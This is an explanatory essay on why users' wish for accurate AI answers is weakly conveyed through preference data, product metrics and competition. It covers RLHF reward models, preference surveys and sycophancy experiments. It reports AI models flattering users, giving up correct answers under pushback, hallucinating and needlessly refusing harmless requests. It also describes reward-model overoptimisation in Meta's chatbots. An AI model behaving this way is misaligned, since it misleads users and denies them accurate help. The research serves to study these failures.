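# Why what users say they want fails to steer AI models through market feedback

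## How a user's wish is supposed to reach a model

When asked what they want from AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, people most often say truthfulness. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026), 49% of 1,500 survey respondents asked for it, more than twice the share for any other value. Unreliability was the most common worry in Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*. Yet assistants still hallucinate, presenting false statements as fact, and still tend towards sycophancy, agreeing with, flattering or validating users at the expense of accuracy.

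It seems odd that a common wish among users would fail to steer AI models. Companies that sell to the public usually have to cater to what the public wants, and AI companies compete hard and collect a great deal of data on how people react to their products. One has to know how a company makes an assistant to see where such a wish might get lost.

### From raw text to an assistant

Developers build a model in two broad stages. In the first, pre-training, they train a neural network on a very large collection of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Users have no say at this stage. The resulting base model continues documents. It may follow a question with an answer or with more questions of the same sort, because the collection contains text of both kinds.

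Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how the company updates ChatGPT. Developers first fine-tune the model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. They then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model generates responses to prompts, a scoring system rates them, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely. When the scores come from people's judgments of answers, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

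Those judgments arrive as preference data. A typical record holds a prompt, two answers to it and a label showing which one somebody preferred. That person is often a rater, whom the company pays to compare or score answers, and sometimes an end user, who is using the product for their own purposes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, also lists experts, other AI models and automatic checkers as possible judges. The choice of judges matters because the later stages can learn only the distinctions that the judges draw.

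### Turning choices into scores

People cannot score every answer that training generates, so developers train a second model to stand in for them. This reward model takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. Developers commonly fit it with a formula from 1952 that bears the names of the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. If rA and rB are the scores of answers A and B, then

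P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If A and B have equal scores, the formula gives each a probability of one half. If A scores 3 and B scores 2, it gives A a probability of 0.73, so A should win about 73 comparisons in 100. A difference of 2 gives 0.88. Scores of 13 and 12 give the same 0.73 as scores of 3 and 2, so comparisons can determine only the differences between scores, not their absolute level, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains. A high score therefore doesn't show that an answer is good, since one answer in a pair wins even if both are false.

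Fitting the reward model uses the formula in reverse, working from people's recorded choices back to the scores. For each record, the training procedure takes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice, then adjusts the model to reduce that penalty. A score gap of 1 in favour of the chosen answer gives a penalty of 0.31, while the same gap in favour of the rejected answer gives 1.31. Economists call this a binary logit model of choice. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the reward model only approximates human preferences, because nobody observes the true reward.

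Suppose 73 raters out of 100 pick a confident wrong answer over a hesitant right one. Working as designed, the formula fits scores that put the wrong answer about one point ahead, and reinforcement learning pushes the assistant towards answers like it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, covers this case in its warning against treating preference data as ground truth.

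### Release, and the next round

OpenAI uses several reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. The relative weights of these signals affect the result. OpenAI then tests a candidate model on fixed sets of questions, has staff try it, and runs safety checks. Finally, it runs an A/B test, giving random groups of users different versions of the product and comparing their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side choices and patterns of use.

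*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), from Meta, gives a fuller account of the whole loop. It describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In a typical round, the team sampled conversations, asked trained annotators to rank alternative replies by how engaging they were, fitted Bradley–Terry reward models to the rankings and trained a new chat model against the scores. It then gave the new model to about 10% of traffic for seven days while another 10% kept the old one. The team judged the new model by engagement metrics, which are measures of use. "Breadth" measured how regularly people engaged at all, and "depth" measured how much they engaged once they had started.

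Seven of the eight versions that Meta tested after the public launch beat the baseline, with gains in depth of up to 19.4%. The exception was version 12, whose replies the reward model estimated to be better than the previous version's 70.7% of the time on user traffic, well above the usual 50 to 65%. Yet depth fell by 2.9% and breadth barely changed. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the model into regions where the reward model's scores were no longer reliable, and they now aim to keep win rates below 65%. The characters are meant for entertainment and company, and the A/B tests did not measure truth, so the case provides little direct evidence about accuracy. It does show that a reward model's scores can rise without people engaging more, even when engagement is the company's only goal.

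### Three channels

A wish for accuracy could enter this process through preference data, through product metrics or through competition for customers.

Preference data are the most direct route. If raters and users choose the accurate answer, the reward model learns to score accuracy highly, and reinforcement learning trains the assistant to give answers that score highly.

Companies use product metrics mostly to choose which version of a model to release. If a less accurate version draws more thumbs-down clicks or drives users away, an A/B test should show it, and the company can hold that version back. Product metrics can also be used in training, as preference data is. Meta's team trained models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up, and used the predictions to select training examples. OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data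 as a reward signal in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which it withdrew within days because the model was sycophantic.

Competition affects the whole company by changing what it spends its people and money on. In December 2025, with Google's Gemini catching up, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red". Fortune (2025) reported that he told employees the company would delay other projects, including advertising, to improve ChatGPT. According to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’*, the memo named personalisation, speed, reliability and the ability to handle a wider range of questions. Competition was pushing OpenAI to improve its product, but "reliability" can mean staying online as well as getting facts right, and personalisation may make answers less accurate.

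### The argument for market steering

Together the channels suggest an argument that the market will steer assistants towards accuracy. It needs five premises:

1. Users want accurate answers.
2. They act on that want when they judge answers.
3. Companies record those judgments faithfully.
4. Companies optimise what they record.
5. Rivals take customers from companies that do not.

If all five premises hold, a company that tolerates avoidable errors will see the damage in its data or, if not there, in its revenue. The following sections test each premise against experiments, product decisions and economic models.

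The argument deserves to be taken seriously, because some of what users want clearly does reach the model. Meta's characters used to answer many Hindi speakers in English, and the reward model was itself biased towards English replies. The team collected extra comparisons to correct the bias and added training examples drawn from the failures, and the failure rate on a hard test set fell from 75% to 1.5%. Needless refusals on user traffic dropped from over 20% to under 5% during the project. But users notice at once when a reply is in the wrong language or a harmless request is refused, whereas an invented book title looks just like a real one.

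The process therefore depends heavily on users acting on what they want when they judge answers. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked a random sample of 50 conversations in which people had compared models' answers. Twelve responses contained factual claims, nine of those had at least one error, and in two cases the user picked the option with the most mistakes. Two cases are too few to establish a rate, but each would enter a preference dataset as a vote for the less accurate answer. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, found more generally that people's declared priorities poorly predict which concrete features their ratings favour.

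It is doubtful for a simpler reason that feedback records users' wishes faithfully. When a rater picks one of two replies, the choice doesn't show why they preferred it or how strongly, and it depends on what the company asked. Meta's annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were, so a rater who cared about accuracy had little chance to show it.

In May 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that it had used its hallucination tests more to track progress than to block launches, and promised to treat hallucination as grounds for blocking one. Meta's results suggest that qualities a company isn't mainly optimising for may decline. Version 7 of its chat model scored 79.5% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 83.6% for the Llama model that Meta used as its baseline.

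Data complicate the last premise, about rivals. *Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces* models two platforms whose recommendations improve with the data users supply, and finds that competition does not perfectly align the platforms with what users want.

Some of the premises matter more than others. Because the channels run in parallel, a wish that raters miss could still reach the model through lost customers. But users who cannot tell that an answer is false have no reason to mark it down, use the product less or cancel a subscription, which weakens all three channels. Companies can, however, train for correctness without relying on users to recognize it. OpenAI listed correctness as a separate reward signal, and an automatic checker can grade a sum without asking anyone which answer they prefer.

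### Wishes that do not arrive and wishes that are hard to grant

Persistent errors do not by themselves refute any of the premises, because the company may correctly understand what users want but not know how to provide it.

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, give an example of each situation. In the first, a drug company sponsors a medical model that then leans towards the sponsor's products. The doctor's wish for the best treatment is known, but the model isn't trained to meet it because the sponsor has a reason to pursue something else. In the second, developers try to build what the user wants but fail because training is noisy and the task is difficult. Better training methods would help only in the second case. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) likewise argues that technical advances don't remove the mismatch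 if a provider has little reason to serve the user.

One way to tell the two situations apart is to check whether another model already does better. Hallucination depends partly on what a model knows and partly on what it does when it does not know. *Behold Mythos!*, a report on the release of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, notes that the model ranked first among the models tested on recall of facts but only 15th on how often models refuse or admit ignorance instead of answering wrongly. Filling the gaps in a model's knowledge may be a hard technical problem, but fourteen models with poorer recall did better on the second measure, so guessing less than Fable 5 did was evidently possible.

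However, a model that abstains more often can also give fewer correct answers. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions that it must answer without looking anything up. It gives more correct answers but also more incorrect ones, and its net score is slightly lower than the older model's. To choose well how often a model should abstain, a company needs to know how many extra errors users would accept for an extra correct answer. A survey that records only that users want the truth doesn't measure this.

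Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale cite evidence that base models' confidence matches their accuracy fairly well, and that models often become overconfident during post-training. If that is right, models have part of what users ask for before users' preferences enter training, and often lose it during the stage that should convey those preferences. Post-training mixes many signals, so this does not yet show that human judgments cause the loss.

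## What people say they want from AI, and what a stated want shows

The first of the five premises is that users want accurate answers, and the evidence for it comes mostly from asking them. But what people say they want can differ from what they choose, and both can differ from what they would choose if they knew which answers were true.

### Three kinds of preference

A stated preference is what a person says they want when asked, without having to give anything up for it. A revealed preference is what a person's choices imply they want, given what they knew when choosing. An informed preference is what they would choose if they could see every relevant quality, including whether an answer is true.

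Suppose a woman tells a pollster that an AI assistant should give a source for every claim. A week later she asks an assistant how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge and sees three answers. One runs to a page and has a source for every sentence, one is short and correct, and one is short, friendly and wrong. She picks the friendly one. Her stated preference is for the sourced answer, but a company that followed it would give her page-long answers she doesn't read. Her revealed preference is for the friendly answer, and training on it would make the assistant less accurate. Her informed preference is for the short, correct answer, which she would have picked if she could have seen which answers were true, because she only wanted sources as a way of knowing what to believe.

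Economists usually assume that revealed preferences match people's real interests. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, name five conditions that make this assumption risky: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing, and costs and benefits that fall at different times. Their evidence comes mainly from saving and investing, but the same conditions are easy to find when people use AI.

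Accepting a default reveals little about what a person wants. At four companies that changed the rules of their retirement plans, between 25% and 43% of employees were in the plan six months after being hired when they had to sign up themselves, compared with between 86% and 96% when the company enrolled them unless they objected. Using the assistant that came with a phone may reveal just as little.

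People normally learn from their mistakes. New credit card holders pay four times as much in fees as experienced ones, and each time they pay a fee, their chance of paying it again the next month falls by a third. A user who never discovers that an AI model's answer was false can't learn from the mistake in this way.

Even when people know all the facts, they can fail to do what they said they would because they weigh effort and benefits differently when the time comes to act. Beshears and colleagues give an example with a drawback of 4 now and a benefit of 6 one period later, for someone who counts anything that isn't immediate at half its value. If the action is checking an answer, the drawback is the effort and the benefit is the trouble that checking saves. A week before, the effort counts as 2 and the benefit as 3, so the person sincerely intends to check. When the moment comes, the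 effort counts as 4 and the benefit still as 3, so they don't. A gap between what people say and what they do therefore doesn't show that they were insincere.

Nobody can observe a fully informed preference. Beshears and colleagues use the term for the choices of people with real training in the matter, and those choices are probably the nearest substitute. They warn that a little education often leaves choices unchanged, so a one-line notice that a chatbot can make mistakes may not bring users' choices much closer to what they would choose if they knew the truth.

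### Whom the researchers asked, and what

The 49% figure for truthfulness comes from PRISM, a public dataset collected in late 2023. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the researchers recruited 1,500 people through Prolific, an online service that supplies paid study participants. In the United Kingdom and the United States, they drew samples of 300 that matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity. They recruited everyone else through 33 single-country studies. PRISM is more diverse than most such datasets but still leans towards white, Western and English-speaking people. Its "75 countries" also slightly overstates its spread, since the participants whom Chen and colleagues analysed were born in 75 countries but lived in 35.

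In PRISM, participants filled in a survey and then held up to seven conversations with AI models. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant scored every answer. The data therefore link what people say they want to how the same people rate actual answers.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale sorted responses to one survey question into a list of values. The question asked participants to imagine instructing an AI model and to write two to five sentences on how it should behave. Truthfulness was the most common value, followed by friendliness and care (23%), usefulness and politeness (22% each), and safety (21%). Nobody asked for a less truthful model. Sorting free text takes judgment, and two people who independently coded a tenth of the responses agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The exact shares are therefore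 uncertain, although truthfulness leads by a wide margin.

Responses averaged 40 words, so people wrote down whatever came to mind first. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out that people tend to leave out wants that are already satisfied, and that recent news affects what they think of. Truthfulness may have ranked first partly because 2023 models often lacked it and the press had reported this. For the same reasons, the 51% who didn't mention truthfulness may still have wanted it.

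The lead disappears when people can rate every attribute as important. The same participants rated the importance of several attributes from 0 to 100. Among the participants Chen and colleagues analysed, being factual and informative averaged 88.7, slightly below helpfulness at 89.6 and slightly above fluency at 86.8. Ratings like these also don't show what people would give up for accuracy.

For *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans from online panels in March 2024. Respondents rated how important four criteria were to them when choosing AI services, on a similar scale from 1 to 7.

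| Criterion | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and reliability | 6.02 | 5.14 |
| Safety | 5.65 | 5.29 |
| Reducing bias | 5.54 | 4.75 |
| Promoting positive social values | 4.55 | 4.43 |

Accuracy came first in the United States, but safety was slightly ahead in Germany. Over a quarter of the German respondents never used AI, compared with about a tenth of the Americans, and people who used it more rated all four criteria as more important. Many of the German answers therefore came from people with little or no experience of an assistant getting something wrong.

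During one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to be interviewed by a version of Claude, and 80,508 people across 159 countries took part. One question was what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand. Claude sorted the answers into nine categories, the largest of which was professional excellence at 18.8%. Accuracy wasn't a category. But when the interviewer asked how AI could develop in ways contrary to what they valued, the most common concern was unreliability at 26.7%, ahead of jobs and the economy at 22.3%. People seem to want accuracy mainly for the sake of something else, such as finishing work early or understanding a diagnosis. They still really want it, but this suggests they might give up some accuracy if doing so served the larger purpose.

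Only 10.8% of interviewees raised sycophancy, which ranked twelfth of thirteen concerns, just below the worry that AI was too restricted (11.7%). That figure may understate how much people would mind sycophancy, because someone who mistakes flattery for an honest opinion has no reason to complain. The interviewees were also active users of one company's product, so the sample probably leaves out people who had given up on AI because of its errors.

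### What people mean by truthfulness

Most of the PRISM participants who asked for truthfulness used a word such as "factual" or "accurate" without explaining it. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that those who did explain wanted different things. Some wanted the model to collect all sides of a question and let them decide. Others wanted claims with reliable sources, preferably ones that reflected expert consensus. A smaller group trusted procedures such as peer review and fact-checking. Still others wanted knowledge even if it was unpopular, and thought that political correctness or censorship hindered it.

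A single answer often can't satisfy all of them. If a user asks about a disputed medical treatment, an answer that gives only the expert consensus will please the second group but look one-sided to the first, and it may look like censorship to the last. One PRISM participant asked a model about the safety of COVID vaccines and dismissed its factually correct replies as propaganda. The idea of an informed preference is harder to apply here, because the user and the model's developer disagree about what counts as seeing that the answer is true. A company that trains one model on all its users' choices has to average their conflicting demands somehow.

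The disagreement, though, is mostly about contested subjects and whom to trust on them. An invented book title or a wrong date is an error under any of these ideas of truth, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found errors like these when they checked conversations. Many participants also asked models to admit uncertainty, and one wrote that a model without an answer should say so and not make one up. So the first premise is most secure for plain matters of fact, where people with very different views of truth want the same thing.

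### What people would give up for accuracy

Asking for the truth is easy, and somebody writing principles for an AI is unlikely to request pleasant falsehoods. Economists have traditionally dismissed such statements as cheap talk. They also describe a hypothetical bias, in which people say they would pay or do more than they actually do when the choice is real. Beshears and colleagues report that two-thirds of surveyed employees at one company said they were saving too little for retirement. A third of those said they would increase their contributions within two months, but almost none did.

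Beshears and colleagues still think that stated wants deserve some weight. About 70% of American smokers said they wanted to quit, and 41% had stopped for at least a day in the previous year while trying to quit. Most of them were still smoking, but the wish was strong enough to make many of them act. To find out whether the wish for accuracy is also strong enough to make people act, we have to look at what they will give up for it.

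Some researchers have put a price on accuracy with discrete choice experiments, in which people choose between imaginary products that differ in price and other features. *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*, a systematic review of such experiments, found that people would pay between $0.08 and $0.26 more, per month or per visit, for each extra percentage point of diagnostic accuracy. Another estimate was that they would give up 0.7 minutes per point. If those rates stay constant, ten points would be worth between $0.80 and $2.60, or seven minutes. These are modest sums for medical advice, where errors can be dangerous, and people might well pay less for a more accurate film recommendation.

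*Women's Preferences and Willingness to Pay for AI Chatbots in Women's Health*, an experiment in China, measured how much participants valued accuracy and other qualities. They valued a chatbot with 100% accuracy at 9.9 yuan more than one with 60%. They valued text that was very easy to understand at 9.6 yuan more than text that was hard to understand, and very practical information at 11.5 yuan more than very impractical information. The value of accuracy didn't rise evenly. An increase from 60% to 70% was worth 5.9 yuan, while an increase from 60% to 90% was worth only 6.7 yuan, and the difference between those amounts is well within the margin of error.

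In consumer polls, people say they want accurate AI but are split on paying more for it. In Rev's *Consumers Value AI Over Netflix, But Won't Pay More*, only 15% of Americans would accept less accuracy to pay less, yet 39% wouldn't pay more for a significantly more accurate tool. EMARKETER's *Consumers will pay up for more accurate AI responses* reports a 2025 survey by the company Pearl in which 61% of millennials and 42% of Generation Z said they would pay for AI if it gave better, more accurate answers. Companies commissioned both polls and neither involved real payments, so the percentages deserve little trust. Still, many people plausibly feel they are already owed accuracy and resent paying extra for it.

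All of these figures are open to hypothetical bias. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) shows how an experiment can avoid it. Participants received some money and could bid for the use of an AI tool on a task that paid $0.50 if they succeeded. The experimenters then drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much got the tool and paid the price, not their bid. Bidding too high risks overpaying and bidding too low risks missing a bargain, so participants do best by bidding what the tool is worth to them. Someone who bids $0.25 presumably thinks they have at least an even chance of success with the tool. The same procedure could measure how much people would pay for accuracy if experimenters told bidders how often each tool was right.

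*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments in which participants could answer questions with the help of AI advice that was usually wrong. When the experimenters paid for accuracy, participants sought and followed the advice less often and got more answers right, so they must have been able to take more care all along. This is consistent with people really wanting accuracy, but only weakly when little is at stake, as with many everyday questions to a chatbot.

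Businesses and developers already pay for better models. *State of AI* (2026), a study of usage on OpenRouter, which offers access to many companies' models, found that models priced 10% lower were used only about 0.5% to 0.7% more. Some expensive models were among the most popular, which the study attributes to a preference for quality and reliability. But better models tend to cost more, so a comparison across models can't show how customers would respond if one model's price changed. Quality also includes much besides factual accuracy, and a person asking about history may not discover an error the way a developer does when a program fails to run.

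Having to wait for an answer also puts users off, but the effect is fairly small. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied 324,029 conversations from compar:IA, a French government site where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. Congestion at the companies that run the models made some answers slower than usual for their length. Visitors were not detectably more likely to vote for the slower answers, and each doubling of the wait for the first exchange made them 1.3 percentage points less likely to ask a second question. Since congestion doesn't make an answer better, the study can't show whether people would wait for a more accurate one.

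People's choices between answers can at least show whether accuracy matters to them, even when they give up nothing by choosing. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, analysed about 128,000 votes from Arena, another site for comparing anonymous answers, and had an AI model score each answer's accuracy from 0 to 10. Accuracy affected votes more than any other feature they measured. With style and model held equal, a typical voter would choose an answer scoring 7 over one scoring 3 in 73% of cases. But the same voter would choose a 10 over a 7 only 57% of the time, less than the 60% for an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival. An estimated 16% of users gave accuracy no weight, though some of that may reflect scoring mistakes by the AI model.

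The Arena votes and the Chinese experiment both suggest that people care a good deal about avoiding a bad answer and much less about the difference between a fairly good answer and a better one. Their reasons may differ, because the Chinese participants knew the accuracy of each imaginary chatbot, so their choices reflect what the improvement was worth to them. Arena voters had to judge accuracy for themselves and may have missed the smaller errors.

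### Complaints and checking

The best evidence that people mean what they say they want comes from the interviews with Claude users. At some point in their interview, 37% of people said that unreliability got in the way of good decisions, and 79% of those spoke from first-hand experience. By contrast, only 46% of those who worried that AI would weaken people's thinking had seen it happen. Nearly half of all lawyers described running into unreliability themselves. The interviewer hadn't asked about accuracy, and these people had particular failures to describe, so they weren't just giving an answer that sounded respectable.

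Many users also put effort into making sure answers are accurate. Nearly a fifth of interviewees said that AI could lose them time, and almost all of those had experienced it. Anthropic's category combines checking answers with rising workloads, so the share who lose time to checking must be smaller. One American described a permanent "fact-check tax" on everything an assistant says. Spending ten minutes verifying a citation shows that someone will give up time for accuracy, which a survey answer can't show.

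However, people check only when they suspect an error, so this evidence is limited to the errors they notice or fear. It also usually doesn't reach the company's data. A lawyer who looks up a case, finds that it doesn't exist and closes the tab has acted on the want for accuracy, but unless they report the error, the company may see only that the conversation ended.

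## How people rate accurate and agreeable answers

Companies learn much more from users' quick judgments, such as voting between two answers or continuing with the same assistant, than from users' efforts to check facts. The market argument's second premise is that people also reward accuracy in these quick judgments. The main reason to doubt this is that people like to hear that they are right, and accurate answers sometimes contradict them.

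### The parts of sycophancy

Researchers use "sycophancy" to describe an assistant agreeing with an opinion because the user holds it, flattering the user or their work, accepting the user's framing of a situation without question, or giving up a correct answer when the user objects.

Accepting a user's framing is probably the hardest of these to notice. The Decoder describes a person who asked whether it was okay to hang their trash on a tree in a park without bins. OpenAI's GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable" and blamed the park for not providing bins. The most popular reply from a person on Reddit explained that the park had no bins because visitors are meant to take their trash home. A fact-check would find little wrong with GPT-4o's answer, even though it overlooked this.

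A model can be very sycophantic in one way and less so in another. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: a baseline with no special instructions, and versions told to be objective, mildly sycophantic ("soft") or extremely sycophantic ("hard"). The soft and hard versions both validated users in 94% of responses, but the hard version accepted the user's framing in 72% of responses and the soft version in 59%. When the researchers described the same quarrel from each side, the hard version told both people they weren't at fault in 63% of cases, compared with 41% for the soft version. The baseline was at least as prone as the soft and hard versions to praise work more warmly once a user said they liked it.

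Agreeing with a user is often correct, as when someone says that Canberra is the capital of Australia. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) therefore counts agreement as sycophantic only when the assistant should have corrected, qualified or resisted what the user said. Many studies don't make this distinction, so their results are harder to interpret.

### What preference data reward

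In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) presented the first evidence that preference data reward sycophancy. They found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

To find out whether human judgments might be responsible, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which paid raters had chosen the more helpful answer. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. The researchers then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning if the others were equal. No feature changed it by more than about six percentage points, for example from 50% to 56%. Matching the user's beliefs was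 consistently among the features with the largest effect, but raters also favoured truthful answers.

Sharma and colleagues then directly tested whether people prefer accuracy or agreement when the two conflict. They wrote prompts around 266 common misconceptions and asked people to choose between an answer that convincingly endorsed the misconception and one that corrected it and explained why. People usually chose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. These raters didn't hold the misconceptions themselves and couldn't look anything up, so their mistakes suggest that they couldn't always tell which answer was true, rather than that they enjoyed agreement.

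Anthropic trained the reward model for Claude 2 partly on human choices, and it made similar mistakes. It scored the sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time.

The newer study by Bhattacharjee and colleagues separates justified agreement from other agreement. It covers HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena (votes by visitors to the Arena site) and Community Alignment (choices by annotators in five countries). For each dataset, the researchers subtracted the share of comparisons in which people preferred the less agreeable answer from the share in which they preferred the more agreeable one.

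| Dataset | All claims | Correct factual claims | Mistaken claims about morals or relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6% | +14.5% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6% | +14.2% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | +1.5% | +4.1% | −2.3% |

Raters prefer agreeable answers only weakly overall, and in all three datasets the most common result was that both answers were equally agreeable. Raters also clearly prefer agreement when the user has a fact right, and in that case rewarding agreement also rewards accuracy. These findings weaken the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter because they like flattery.

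The Arena figure for morals and relationships is more worrying because voters there favoured agreement most strongly when the user was wrong. Their general preference for agreement was also about twice as large when the stakes were high (16.3%) as when they were low (7.8%). Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that training a model on many cases of justified agreement may teach it that agreement is rewarded, so that it also agrees with users who are wrong.

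### Ratings of assistants that disagree

A single vote doesn't show how people feel about an assistant after a whole conversation. Naveed and Fain first tested their four versions without human participants, on questions where a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer. At the end, the objective version was right on 81.9% of questions, the baseline on 59.6%, the soft version on 44.7% and the hard version on 8.7%. On a general knowledge test without this pressure, all four scored between 53% and 55%. The instructions changed how consistently the model kept its answers under pressure but hardly affected its general knowledge.

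They then had 200 people discuss three policy proposals with one of the versions. The proposals were stronger moderation of social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. Participants rated the objective version, which had best resisted pressure to give wrong answers, as less respectful and less satisfying than each of the others, and as less trustworthy than the baseline. On a scale from 1 to 5, its average for respect was 3.66, compared with 4.47 for the hard version. The baseline had the highest averages for satisfaction (4.41) and trust (4.26), while the objective version scored 3.76 and 3.73.

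The study doesn't show that people prefer wrong answers, because nobody in it rated a right answer against a wrong one. The accuracy figures came from a separate test, and the question of whether a country should adopt a four-day week has no correct answer. Someone who is fairly sure of a view can also reasonably trust a source a little less when it contradicts them.

Tone could also explain some of the result. Naveed and Fain told the objective version to push back directly, skip unnecessary praise and point out flawed assumptions even when not asked. They told the sycophantic versions to be warm. Participants who rated the objective version low on respect may have disliked its tone more than its disagreement, and Naveed and Fain acknowledge that their study can't separate the two.

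Frank feedback also had no obvious benefit that might have won people over. In a second study, 198 people drafted emails and revised them with help from one of the versions. Those with the objective version added about 15 words on average, compared with 9 for the baseline, but the study could not detect any improvement in quality over the baseline group's final emails.

People find disagreement harder to accept when it is about their own behaviour. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on personal conflicts. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a dilemma in which Reddit users had judged the person to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either defended or criticised them. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that either took their side or opposed them.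 Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) added a third experiment in the journal version, which has the same title, bringing the total to 2,405 participants.

People rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the two original experiments, they also trusted the sycophantic model more and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. But after the live conversations, those who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot were 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship.

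In the first of these experiments, Cheng and colleagues wrote each reply in both a warm, human style and a neutral, machine-like style. The style made no significant difference to how people rated the reply's quality, so friendliness alone can't explain why people preferred the replies that took their side.

Participants also don't seem to have knowingly chosen comfort over honesty. They called the sycophantic chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest" about as often as they did the other one. They may have wanted an impartial opinion and believed they had received one. If so, their ratings show their revealed preference but are little evidence of what they would have preferred had they known the chatbot was sycophantic.

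The other chatbot, however, was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The sycophantic chatbot endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial assistants do. The live experiment therefore compared something close to an ordinary assistant with one that condemned the user whatever they had done. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version and explain that people often took "neutral" replies as support.

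In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people hold short conversations about a personal problem with three unlabelled chatbots. A sycophantic chatbot affirmed their views, a neutral one set out several perspectives without taking a side, and another questioned their reasoning. All three had the same instructions on tone. When asked which they would most want to continue talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic chatbot, well above the one-third expected by chance.

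People chose the sycophantic chatbot for reasons that had little to do with accuracy. They were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging chatbot more often said that its advice was the most objective. In a separate study by the same researchers, people said they valued emotional support and recognition of their strengths much less from an AI model than from someone close to them. So the sycophantic chatbot attracted people by offering support that people say they mostly want from friends and family.

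The attraction doesn't seem to wear off quickly. Over three weeks of conversations, participants with the sycophantic chatbot felt increasingly understood and consistently found it more helpful than the other group found the neutral one. By the end, they were also slightly less satisfied with their interactions with real people (5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group).

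Ibrahim and colleagues also did not let participants choose an ordinary assistant. The underlying model tends to be sycophantic by default, so they used a second step to remove validating language from the neutral chatbot's replies. Their result therefore shows that people prefer a sycophantic chatbot to one that is less affirming than usual. To learn whether people want more affirmation than they already get, researchers have to compare an ordinary assistant with a more affirming version of it.

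### Ratings of assistants that flatter more

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) ran an experiment with 1,510 Americans. Each participant made ten decisions from a set of thirty, such as how much money to share with a stranger, how much to invest in a fund or how much tax somebody owed. They first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after talking to a chatbot for up to four minutes.

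One chatbot had instructions that imitated the style of products such as ChatGPT. The other had the same instructions plus a request to help the participant feel confident in their leaning. The ordinary chatbot was already slanted, with 62% of the considerations it raised supporting the participant's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic one.

After each conversation, participants rated how useful and enjoyable it was and said whether they wanted the same chatbot for a future task. The researchers acted on one of these choices for a random 1% of participants, which gave everyone some reason to answer honestly. Half of the conversations used GPT-4o and half used the newer GPT-5.2, so the effect of extra sycophancy can be compared with the effect of a better model.

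| Measure | Average | Effect of extra sycophancy | Effect of the newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness (1 to 5) | 3.52 | −0.07 | +0.18 |
| Enjoyment (1 to 5) | 3.51 | −0.03 | +0.12 |
| Wanted the same chatbot again | 65% | −1.5 points | +5.3 points |

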